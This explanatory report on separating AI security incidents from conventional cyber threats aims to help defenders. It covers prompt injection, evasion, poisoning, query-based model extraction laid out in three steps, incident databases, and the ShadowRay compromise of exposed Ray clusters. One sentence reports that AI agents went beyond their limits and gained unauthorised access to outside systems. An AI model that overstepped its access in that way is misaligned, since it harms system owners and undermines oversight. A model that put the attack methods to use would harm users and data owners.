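# Telling AI security threats from cybersecurity threats in incident reports and threat intelligence

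## What the two kinds of threat are, and how they are reported

An AI security threat exploits how an AI model works: the inputs it reads, the data it learned from, or the way it uses these to produce an answer. A conventional cyber threat exploits ordinary software, networks, credentials or people, and can affect an organisation whether or not it runs any AI. One product is often exposed to both, because an AI system is also software, with servers, passwords and staff. Anyone reporting an incident in such a system has to work out which kind of threat caused it, because the repair and the warning that other organisations need both depend on the answer.

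Suppose an insurer's website has a chatbot that can look up customer records, and a few hundred of those records later turn up for sale. An attacker may have typed a message that made the chatbot retrieve and display other people's policies. This would be a prompt injection, which is text placed where a language model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Or the attacker may have stolen the password to the customer database without using the chatbot at all.

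If a prompt caused the leak, the insurer's engineers should first cut the chatbot off from the records, and later let it see only the logged-in customer's record. Changing the database password would not help, because they would have to give the chatbot the new one too. If a stolen password caused the leak, they should revoke the password and search the login records for anything else the thief opened with it. Rewriting the chatbot's instructions would not help. In both cases the same customers have lost the same data, and a newspaper could print the same headline.

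The slower repairs also differ. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026), the founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian firm, writes that a developer can close a flaw in code with more code, but a model that people can talk into leaking data may need retraining or new standing instructions, or its owner may have to accept the risk. This is one practitioner's view, and it leaves out what the insurer would try first, which is to limit what a fooled model can reach.

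*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks tuned to a particular model. These findings favour a stolen password as the explanation, but less strongly than they seem to. The studies date from 2023 and 2024, and an attack on a model can be as simple as a sentence typed into a chat window, which takes about as much effort as a phishing email.

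### Attackers, accidents and tools

In an AI-enabled attack, which some sources call "offensive AI", the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. For example, a criminal might have a language model write phishing emails to the insurer's staff. If one of those emails gets an employee to reveal the database password, the weakness is still a conventional one, because a person believed a false email.

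A non-security AI incident is harm involving an AI system that no attacker caused. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) describes a class of such incidents in phone and data networks, where a badly designed or poorly trained system degrades service or raises costs without a break-in or a leak of personal data. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) divides AI risks in much the same way, into systems that misbehave with no adversary present, attackers who construct inputs to get the result they want, and attackers who use AI themselves.

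The same device can fail by accident or because someone attacks it. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI website that gives its writers' own views and not those of OECD members, uses facial recognition as an example. A system that regularly fails to recognise people with certain features as human may harm them even though nobody has attacked it. If people alter their features so that a home security camera will miss them, they are deliberately deceiving the model, and the owner has to ask how easy the trick is, how many people know it, and which other cameras share the same components.

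The article also lists real accidents alongside real attacks. In one accident, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In one attack, a fraud in China, criminals allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition. The fraud fits two of the terms above because AI was both the tool and the system deceived. Another attack is harder to classify. Fraudulent prompts entered through a dashboard allegedly led an AI trading agent to send away 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. If the attacker got into that dashboard with a stolen login, the attack began with a conventional security weakness and the prompts were only the last step.

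The same article compares four fields that deal with possible harm by whether malicious people are involved, whether an AI system is involved, and whether that system is the target or the weapon. The entries below are this report's reconstruction, based on the article's column headings and the meaning of each field.

| Field | Malicious actor? | AI system involved? | AI system as target? | AI system as weapon? |
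|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Maybe | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| AI security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Offensive AI | Yes | Yes | Maybe | Yes |

Safety is the broadest of the four in one respect because it includes accidents, and the OECD article therefore treats security as part of safety. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects people from the AI system, from security work, which protects the AI system from malicious people. Neither usage is settled, and Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) complain in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that people sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

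### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information does not reach anyone without authorisation. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can access and use the system when they want to. These definitions come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 27000, and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) bases its formal definition of an AI security incident on them.

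Model theft is an attack on confidentiality. The thief obtains a model without consent, either by copying its files or by asking it a large number of questions and training a copy on the answers.

Evasion is an attack on integrity in which the attacker alters an input so that a finished, working model gets it wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of markings added to a stop sign that make a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign, without any tampering with the car or its software.

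Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker adds corrupted examples to the model's training data. If these make the model's answers bad in general, the owner has to withdraw it, which is a loss of availability. In NIST's example of a narrower attack, the attacker plants abusive language in conversation records, and the chatbot still works but starts using such language, which is a loss of integrity. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST guidance, said an attacker needs to control a few dozen training samples.

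These properties describe damage and do not separate AI security threats from conventional ones. Ransomware and poisoning both destroy availability. The insurer's leak breaches confidentiality whether a prompt or a password caused it.

### Wider and narrower uses of "AI security"

Many people count AI security as a part of cybersecurity. NIST announced its guidance on evasion and poisoning in January 2024 as a list of "cyberattacks". The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* listed weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to maintenance, and illustrated them with 23 case studies, some real and some only demonstrated, which it described as cyber-attacks linked to AI vulnerabilities. On this view, asking whether a threat belongs to AI security or cybersecurity is like asking whether an animal is a dog or a mammal. Whether or not AI security is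 counted as part of cybersecurity, the distinction that matters for a response is between AI security threats and *conventional* cyber threats.

Governments also use "AI security" to mean protection against the harm people can do with a capable model. On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes the risks as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In most of these cases nobody attacks the model, which may work exactly as its makers built it. The same press release also uses the other sense when it calls the National Cyber Security Centre the national authority for "cyber security, including AI".

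The Mileva founder's essay adds another sense of "AI security", now common among people who worry about the most advanced models. In this sense, the term means securing the companies that build those models well enough that foreign states cannot steal them. The founder objects that this shifts attention from the technology to the firms. Readers who see "AI security incident" in a report's title can infer little from it until they know which sense the writer meant.

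### Three documents and their readers

An incident report describes a single event, including when it happened, which system it involved, who was harmed and, if investigators found the cause, why it happened. The victim's responders act on it first, and regulators and the people harmed may act on it later. Public collections of AI incidents use a broad definition. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger an "AI hazard", while the AI Incident Database, a large community-run collection, also includes near-harms. By March 2026 that database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to MIT tracker figures cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

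According to Pustozerova and colleagues, AI incident reporting starts from a harm, often caused by a model failure such as a biased or invented answer, while security reporting starts from an attacker who exploits a vulnerability and an operator who suffers for it. Security reports therefore need more information about the attacker.

A vulnerability record describes a weakness in a particular system, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The best-known records are those of CVE, a public list of vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, a record must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected and specify the vulnerability's type or cause. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, includes a record of an AI flaw in GitLab, a platform on which programmers keep their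 code. The record, CVE-2024-3303, lists the affected versions, classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise input used in prompts, and states that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's list of tasks. The summary does not describe a victim or a culprit. The maker uses such a record to write a fix, and administrators use it to check whether their own versions are affected before installing the fix.

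The insurer's stolen password would normally not lead to a CVE record, because the CVE Program defines a vulnerability as an instance of weakness in a product, and a stolen password is not one. A prompt injection might lead to a record if other companies run the same chatbot. Under the rules, the organisations that assign CVE numbers cannot decide solely on the basis that the technology is AI. The decision is still not easy. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should receive numbers, and the group stressed that most of the problems arise in the applications built around models, not in the models.

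A threat-intelligence report describes who the attackers are, if known, what they want and how they work. It usually lists indicators of compromise, which are traces that defenders use to recognise an attack, such as the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a malicious file or the address of a server. Its readers are mostly defenders at organisations that the attackers have not reached yet, or have reached unnoticed. They search their logs for these traces and block what they can.

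Several shared lists tie these documents together:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that everyone can be sure of discussing the same one.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the general types of weakness of which those vulnerabilities are instances.
- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is a method for scoring how severe a vulnerability is.
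- ATT&CK, kept by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against computer networks.
- ATLAS is MITRE's corresponding catalogue for attacks on AI systems.

### Four questions to ask of an incident

The following sections apply the same four questions to every incident. This set of questions is this reference's own, not a published standard, though parts of it resemble existing schemes. The OECD article's comparison already covers target, weapon and malice. The MIT causal taxonomy, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls perhaps the most prominent scheme of its kind, sorts risks by the entity that caused them, by intent and by timing. Neither has a category for the weakness, which determines what the insurer does first.

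1. **What did the attack hit?** It may be a model, the software around it, the data behind it, or a system with no AI in it. Both versions of the insurer's leak end at the customer database, but only one of them passes through the chatbot.
2. **Which weakness did the attacker exploit?** The answer separates an AI security threat from a conventional cyber threat. There may be several weaknesses, since, as Bieringer and colleagues point out, one incident can involve many vulnerabilities and one vulnerability can lead to many incidents. The one to look for is the root cause, the weakness without which the incident would not have happened as it did.
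3. **What did the attacker use?** A language model that writes the phishing email makes the attack AI-enabled. It does not make the stolen password an AI flaw.
4. **Did anyone intend harm?** If nobody did, the event is usually a non-security AI incident, and a search for the culprit wastes time. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, have made this harder to answer. Pustozerova and colleagues point to recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The owners of those systems suffered a real intrusion, whatever anyone at the two companies had intended.

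## What practitioners and incident databases mix up, and the example of a stolen model

To find the weakness behind an incident, an investigator usually has to ask the engineers who built or run the system, and their answers can be misleading. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people who worked on machine-learning products at European start-ups about adversarial machine learning, researchers' term for attacks that exploit how a model works. Many of them mixed up attacks on a model with attacks on a server, sometimes within one sentence.

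### Where engineers draw the line

Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. The participant described a project, drew its stages on a shared digital whiteboard, and said where an attacker might strike. The researchers then described several attacks on models and asked how each would work against the participant's system. Of the 14 participants who returned a questionnaire, nine had doctorates and 12 had some training in machine learning, but only about half had any training in security.

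One participant said that to fool the model with an altered input, an attacker would have to know how the company deployed it "and which keys we use". Keys protect a server, but anyone the company already allows to submit inputs can attempt this attack, called evasion, without stealing a key. Another participant thought membership inference was possible only if someone broke in and logged on to the company's computer. In membership inference, an attacker works out from a model's answers whether a particular record was in its training data, which can be done just by querying the model.

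Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. In machine learning, a backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. One participant who saw the word in the researchers' questionnaire thought of malicious add-on code for Python, which is much closer to the meaning security engineers use.

In another case, a participant who was asked about poisoning said an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, and may have been right. The researchers count this answer as blurring too, because poisoned examples can arrive in data that users upload. But if a company accepts no training data from outside, a poisoner has to break in first, and a report on the incident should name both the break-in and the poisoning.

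The researchers also checked whether participants treated the two fields as one, by counting how often related topics came up together. Participants nearly did so for stolen models. The label for copying a model through its answers coincided six times with the label for a breach of the company's code, which appeared only once without it. For personal data, eleven participants mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but the two labels coincided only twice. Bieringer and colleagues therefore conclude that the boundary was vague, but that participants still did not use the two sets of ideas interchangeably.

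The participants also approached defence against the two kinds of threat differently. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned some defence, and all 13 named a conventional one such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on a model harder, but often the company had adopted it for another reason, as when it retrained a model to improve accuracy. Four participants considered attacks on the model somebody else's responsibility, and seven doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability. After a leak, an engineer with these views might search the login records thoroughly and never look at what people had typed into the model.

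Fifteen interviewees are too few to represent an industry, and all of them worked for organisations with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals declined to take part after internal risk assessments. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but also says they were held online because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the year is probably wrong. Either way, they took place before ChatGPT made many more engineers familiar with prompt-based attacks. The researchers warn that their findings hold only for a limited time, and they leave open whether companies *should* treat the two fields separately.

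*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier study based on interviews at 28 organisations, also found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems and to detect and respond to attacks on them. Newer studies mostly address other questions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, about using language models in their own work. Many admitted that they did not understand what the models can do. This doesn't directly show whether they would confuse a prompt injection with a stolen password, but they would have to tell the two apart on the first day of an incident.

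Specialists have trouble with the boundary too. Pustozerova and colleagues, who gathered the views of 23 experts on incidents involving AI agents, call the line between AI and non-AI security incidents difficult to define. They point out that a coding agent can write insecure code that goes into use. If an attacker later breaks in through that code, the weakness is conventional, even though an AI system created it. An agent may also carry out a dangerous instruction from a properly logged-in user, and whether this counts as a security incident depends on which threats the owner set out to guard against. Better training would have helped the start-up engineers with membership inference, but it would not settle cases like these.

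### How many reported attacks were attacks on AI

The same confusion affects survey figures. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners in an anonymous questionnaire whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based workflows, products or systems. Twenty-four (17.3 percent) said yes. This result could easily be misreported as "one practitioner in six has seen an attack on AI".

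The researchers also asked the 24 to describe what had happened, and only five described an attack on machine learning. Four described conventional attacks, including two in which intruders took over computing resources; one participant complained of crypto-miners, programs that use a victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency. Six described data breaches, which the researchers assumed were unrelated to machine learning, though they weren't sure. The other nine wrote nothing or too little to classify. Counting only the five, the share of practitioners who clearly reported an attack on machine learning falls from 17.3 to 3.6 percent.

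Two of the five incidents concerned driverless cars whose image recognition made dangerous errors. The participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose, and if nobody did, they were non-security AI incidents. In the third case, users of a recruitment system flooded it with spam to improve their chances in a job search. The fourth was a vague account of systems that someone had retrained to give false outputs. In the fifth, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This was poisoning by people who already had permission to handle the data, so they didn't need to get past a password or have any technical skill.

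Another participant described the opposite case, a problem that looked like poisoning but wasn't. One malware family had become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one. The participant blamed a badly configured filter. If an incident report had recorded only that malicious files had degraded the model, investigators would have looked for an attacker when there was none.

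The 19 others did not necessarily answer wrongly. The question was broad, and a criminal who takes over the computers on which a model runs has arguably circumvented an AI-based workflow. But it would be a mistake to read the total as a count of attacks on models. Practitioners' worries were just as mixed. Before naming any attack, Grosse and colleagues asked participants about the most pressing security challenges in their work with AI. The researchers tagged 35 mentions of conventional security, such as access control, and 21 of attacks on machine learning. The largest group, with 52 mentions, concerned data, and many of these replies, such as "data security", could belong to either field.

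The survey is also weak evidence of how often such attacks occur. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, online communities and direct messages, and up to 35 of the participants were academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the figure. People can report only the attacks they notice, and fewer than a third said they knew about attacks on machine learning. Even a real attack can stay unclassified. In one of the start-up interviews, a participant from a cybersecurity company had seen criminals commit semi-automated fraud through "gaps in the AI or the processes", which are two different weaknesses.

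Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) later studied incidents rather than opinions. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents in a database of 32, and examined the attackers' targets and goals, the causes, and possible remedies. Many of the incidents resulted from a failure to follow established good practice in security and privacy. The researchers thought access control might give some protection against direct attacks on AI, but they found little scientific work on what else an organisation should do. They also complained that published accounts omit crucial information about the company and its AI application, so others often cannot tell how to avoid the same incident.

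"Many" out of 32 cannot be read as a worldwide rate, because the collection includes only what organisations publish or are willing to disclose. Conventional causes may also be easier to find, because most companies keep login records and fewer know what a manipulated input looks like. Pustozerova and colleagues' statement that attackers prefer phishing and stolen credentials is based on two studies, one of which is this collection, so their later paper adds no independent evidence on this point.

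### What a database count includes

Public databases are much larger than these studies, but most were built for wider purposes than counting attacks on models. In their taxonomy of AI security incidents, Bieringer and colleagues compare nine collections by the kinds of case they contain: ethical and other non-security cases, security cases, AI security cases, and offensive uses of AI. The entry counts are dated July 2026, but according to the reference list, the researchers consulted several of the databases in June 2024, so some of the counts may be older.

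| Collection | Entries | Kinds of case | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | All four | Research papers, media |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Security | User submissions |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | AI security | User submissions |
| AI Vulnerability Database | over 1,500 | All four | Research papers, media |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | All four | Research papers, media |
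| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | 200 | Offensive use | Media |
| Language Model Vulnerabilities and Exposures | 136 | All four | Research papers, media, user submissions |
| Grosse and colleagues' collection | 32 | All except offensive use | Anonymous reports |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | All four | Research papers, media |

Five of the nine databases mix all four kinds. Suppose one such database contains a traffic camera that misread a shirt, a fraud committed with a faked face, a password stolen from an AI company, and a prompt injection. Only the prompt injection is certainly an attack on how a model works, and the camera error involved no attacker.

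A reader cannot correct for this using the comparison, because it shows which kinds of cases each database includes but not how many entries of each kind there are. The nine databases have more than 24,000 entries in total, though this counts some events more than once because the mixed collections all draw on research papers and the media. About four-fifths of the entries are in the five fully mixed collections. Only the AI Risk Database, with roughly 8 percent of the total, contains AI security cases alone.

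Totals also depend on whether reports or incidents are counted. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had about four times as many reports as incidents, since several articles can describe one event. Someone who wants a larger or smaller number can choose between the two without misstating what the database contains.

Bieringer and colleagues note that most of the databases rely on articles by third parties rather than reports from the organisations affected. Journalists can often establish who was harmed, but they seldom see the server logs that would show how. A rise in entries may therefore reflect more attacks, more use of AI, or more interest from newspapers. The researchers expect the sources to change as laws such as the EU's AI Act make reporting mandatory. The mixture is useful for some purposes, such as when a regulator wants to know about every kind of harm involving AI. But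 counting attacks on models would require each entry to record the weakness, which many newspaper articles do not mention.

A separate category for AI security does not solve the problem by itself. Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they also require harm, which can be a breach of intellectual property rights. They adopted this definition partly to prevent the confusion found in the start-up interviews. That confusion also supports their wider case for separate AI security reports. But the three properties describe damage, so copying a company's model with a stolen password can meet every part of the definition even though the weakness is entirely conventional.

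### Two ways to steal a model

The start-up engineers who worried about theft sometimes left the attack unspecified or referred to more than one. One said the company was very concerned that people might steal its models and training data but did not explain how. Another said the company could put its models on Android phones but did not want anybody to steal them. Elsewhere in the interview, this participant, who claimed no knowledge of security, correctly described a different attack, in which somebody sends the company 100,000 images, collects the results and tries to build a model from them.

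Suppose the insurer from the earlier example has a model that uses a photograph of a car to estimate the cost of repairing it. Training has fixed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. If ω stands for the weights and F for the model, the estimate for a photograph x is F(ω, x). A thief who copies the model's files obtains ω itself and can run the same model on another computer.

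A thief who can only use the insurer's website never sees ω, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Send the model a large number of photographs, x₁, x₂, and so on up to xₙ.
2. Record the estimate for each one, yᵢ = F(ω, xᵢ).
3. Train a new model G, with its own weights θ, until G(θ, xᵢ) is close to yᵢ for most of the photographs.

The theft has succeeded if G also agrees with the insurer's model on photographs that the thief never sent. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers judge such attacks by how many queries they need and how faithfully the copy reproduces the original. Someone who can reach the model directly has no reason to copy it through queries. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy lists this kind of attack, the reverse engineering of existing models, among those reported against real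 systems.

The insurer's commercial loss can be the same with either method, because a competitor can now offer similar estimates without having paid to develop them. The 139 practitioners most often said model theft mattered to them because of the loss of intellectual property, followed by harm to the business and profit for a competitor, and either method can lead to all three.

A thief who has the model's files can do more harm later than one who has only an imitation, though, because some evasion methods require the weights, as do attacks that infer sensitive attributes of the training data. An attacker with an imitation can still design an altered photograph that fools it and then try the photograph on the original model, which it will sometimes fool as well.

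Copying the model and querying it also leave different traces for the insurer's investigators. Someone who copied the files may have left an unfamiliar login, a record that an account opened the weights file, and a large transfer out of the network. The insurer can compute a hash of the file and recognise an unaltered copy if one turns up for sale. Querying leaves none of these traces, because no file is copied and each request may look like one from an ordinary customer. The insurer has to notice an unusual number or pattern of requests, and a careful thief will spread them over many accounts. The first sign may be a rival product that makes the same odd mistakes. Even this is weak evidence, since two companies can train similar models on the same public photographs.

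Containment differs for a similar reason. If someone copied the files, the insurer should respond as it would to the stolen database password, but the thief will still have the whole model once the transfer finishes. If someone is querying the model to copy it, the insurer should suspend the accounts and limit further requests. Acting quickly helps more in this case, because a thief with fewer answers will usually train a worse copy.

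To prevent copying, the insurer can restrict who may read the weights, encrypt them, and keep few copies. Theft by querying is harder to prevent because the insurer wants customers to receive answers. It can limit the number of requests from each account, return a single estimate without a confidence score, and watch for suspicious patterns, but some of these restrictions will also affect honest customers. Grosse and colleagues reported in a 2022 survey that researchers had not agreed on a standard defence, and a year later described attacks and defences as an arms race.

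In the later paper, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about who could reach their data and models. Organisations usually let outsiders either query a model and see its outputs or do neither, and published theft attacks tend to assume more queries than outsiders would get in practice. Limiting queries may therefore defeat many published attacks, but it will not defeat all of them, because some need only a few queries.

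Blocking one method of theft can make the other easier. The start-up that kept its models off Android phones made the files harder to copy, but its customers then had to send their images to a server, where somebody could collect 100,000 answers. Seven of the survey's 139 participants dismissed model theft because outsiders could not query their models. They were right about the attack as the researchers had defined it, which was copying through queries, but an intruder can still copy the files of a model that has no public users. Another participant thought the attack did not apply because the model would probably run on customers' devices, where an attacker would get to know it anyway. A thief may be able to copy the files from such a device without breaking into the company.

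Both methods can also occur in one incident. For example, a thief might query the insurer's model through a customer's stolen login. If anyone can open an account, the thief didn't need the stolen login, and the root cause is still that the model's answers reveal enough to train a copy. If only a few approved garages have access, the thief needed the login, and the report should name both weaknesses.

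*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that model theft falls largely outside existing frameworks for incident response and that there are no clear ways to detect it, attribute it or repair the damage. It lists data leakage among the incidents that already fit established practice. The agenda is right about theft by query, but a copied weights file is a data leak, and a company that has a plan for stolen files can use it immediately. The warning to other companies should also depend on the kind of theft. After a file theft, they need the intruder's addresses and the flaw or login the intruder used. After a theft by query, they need the pattern of requests and accounts so that they can look for it among their own customers.

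## ShadowRay: an ordinary flaw in AI infrastructure

Ray is open-source software that spreads a computing job over a group of linked machines, called a cluster. Companies need this when a model is too large for one machine. In March 2024 the security software firm Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over Ray clusters in medicine, education, cryptocurrency and other fields. The attackers got in by sending commands to an interface that did not check who was sending them, not by deceiving a model or tampering with its training data. Oligo called this flaw ShadowRay, and the name now covers the attacks as well.

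### How the attackers got in

Users submit programs to a Ray cluster through a web dashboard. The interface behind the dashboard had no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run any program on the cluster. On a closed company network, only staff can reach it. But Oligo found that many templates for installing Ray set the dashboard to accept connections on all of a machine's networks, possibly including the public internet.

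To find open dashboards, the attackers submitted a small program that made the machine look up an internet address they were watching. The lookup revealed the machine's address. They could then open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine back to the attacker that lets the attacker type commands on it. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already had a reverse shell or a crypto-miner on them.

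The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, and the first miner the researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The flaw's public record, CVE-2023-48022, appeared on 28 November 2023, after the reverse shell but before the miner, so some attackers may have found the open interface without it.

Oligo reported hundreds of compromised clusters and thousands of servers, which is consistent because a cluster contains many servers. It valued the machines and computing power that attackers might have controlled at almost a billion dollars. This figure reflects the price of the hardware, not what the attackers earned or the victims lost.

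The evidence of theft is weaker. Job records showed that attackers had read the files where machines store scrambled passwords. The researchers also found database passwords, private login keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Attackers could have copied all of these, but for the most part Oligo did not show that attackers had done so. The firm also warned that attackers could steal or alter the models, but gave no example of an altered model.

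### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign by different attackers. Oligo discovered it in early November 2025, but it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's own scheduling feature to run their program on every machine in a cluster. They limited their miners to about 60 percent of the processors and disguised them as ordinary system processes. Infected clusters also searched for other exposed clusters and attacked them.

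Infected machines downloaded the attackers' latest script from GitLab every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and they moved to GitHub five days later. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

This time the researchers reported that attackers had copied database credentials out of a victim's system. One server also gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and training data, though the researchers did not show that anyone had taken it.

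Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Exposed servers aren't necessarily compromised, and some of these were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The number clearly grew, but it is hard to know by how much. A chart caption in the same article gives the growth as tenfold, but a rise from a few thousand to 230,000 would be much larger.

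### A flaw or a feature

Three groups of researchers had reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale, the company that maintains it, in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four but refused to treat the fifth, Ray's missing authentication, as a flaw. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the protection has to come from a network that keeps strangers away from the cluster. It also feared that built-in authentication would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security. But it accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer of protection.

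Oligo replied that Ray's official guide to one common installation method encouraged users to open the dashboard to every network. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not known about the interface. An engineer who can train a model may never have configured a firewall. Anyscale's position was also a little awkward because the clusters it hosted for customers did have authentication.

The CVE Program marked the record "disputed", a tag it uses without deciding which side is right. After Oligo's first report, Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* described the affected clusters as misconfigured and offered users a tool to check for open ports.

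Three days after Oligo published its second report, Anyscale announced the promised feature in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025). Ray 2.52.0 included it, but users had to switch it on. VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVE numbers, gave this insecure default its own number, then withdrew the number in December 2025. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists two reasons for the withdrawal: the default was not a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's security model, and the new number conflicted with the existing one. According to the Ray documentation, authentication is on by default from version 2.59 for clusters started on a user's own machine, with some exceptions, and from version 2.61 for all clusters.

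Both sides agree that a Ray cluster should not be open to the internet, but they disagree about who is responsible when one is. For an incident report, the missing authentication and the open network are both root causes, because fixing either one would have stopped these attackers.

### Did scanners miss it?

Many companies rely on scanners that compare their software with lists of known vulnerabilities. Oligo said that many scanners ignored disputed records, and that OSV, Google's database of flaws in open-source software, did not include this flaw. OSV now lists it in *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Oligo sells a product that it presents as an alternative to such scanners, so its claims need independent support.

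Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) describes a check for the flaw in the widely used scanner Nessus. Tenable published the check on 19 April 2024, nearly five months after the CVE record and more than three weeks after Oligo's report, so customers who depended on Nessus got no warning from it during the first campaign. This confirms a gap in scanner coverage, though one scanner doesn't show how many others missed the flaw.

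The gap's effect on defenders is harder to establish. No scanner could have matched the September 2023 intrusion to a CVE record, because none existed yet. A warning in December might have prompted some companies to close the port before the miners arrived in February. Yet by November 2025 the flaw was in the main databases, and far more servers were exposed than before. An alert would also have been less useful than usual, because there was no fixed version to install and a scanner that only lists installed software would flag safe clusters along with exposed ones.

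Defenders needed to know whether a stranger could reach the dashboard. Anyscale's tool tests for this, but the company warns that it can miss a port that a firewall has rerouted. It can also flag a port that already requires a password.

Another Ray flaw shows how much faster the system for handling vulnerabilities works when the vendor accepts the problem. CVE-2025-62593 let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer who was using Ray. Anyscale fixed it in November 2025. On 17 August 2026 CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam (2026) wrote in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that users of old versions only needed to upgrade.

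The disputed flaw apparently never entered that catalogue, despite two reported campaigns. *anyscale ray Vulnerabilities*, a page by the aggregator RadicalNotion.AI, shows only one of Ray's seven CVEs in the catalogue, added on the same August day. The flaw may have been left out because it had no patch, but the omission meant that no catalogue deadline required federal agencies to isolate their clusters.

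### The four questions

The attack hit AI infrastructure, meaning the machines that train and run models and whatever those machines could reach. It was deliberate, and the attackers mostly wanted to make money by using other people's processors.

The weakness was conventional, but public records classify it in different ways. Bishop Fox, one of the groups that found it, classed it as missing authentication for a critical function. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) lists it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into sending requests on their behalf. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022* attributes it to insufficient input checking.

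Someone may have confused two CVE numbers. Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* attached request forgery to CVE-2023-48022 and missing authentication to CVE-2023-48023. But OSV's *CVE-2023-48023* (2023) assigns request forgery to the second number. The error matters because an engineer who trusted the NVD category might restrict which addresses the server can contact but leave the dashboard open to strangers.

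The attackers' tools were mostly ordinary cryptocurrency miners and scripts. Lumelsky and Elbaz inferred from explanatory comments in the second campaign's code that a language model had written some of it, and they described the campaign as using AI to attack AI. If they are right, the attack was AI-enabled, but the cluster needed the same protection as it would against human-written code.

R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* calls the case the first known attack targeting AI workloads. This describes the target fairly, although "first known" is Oligo's own claim. The urgent work was to take the cluster off the internet and replace every password, key and token it held. The warning in the port checker for Ray tells users to shut down an exposed cluster immediately and says that anything the cluster had access to could be at risk. A defender who reads only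 "attack on AI" could easily start by testing prompts or retraining a model instead.

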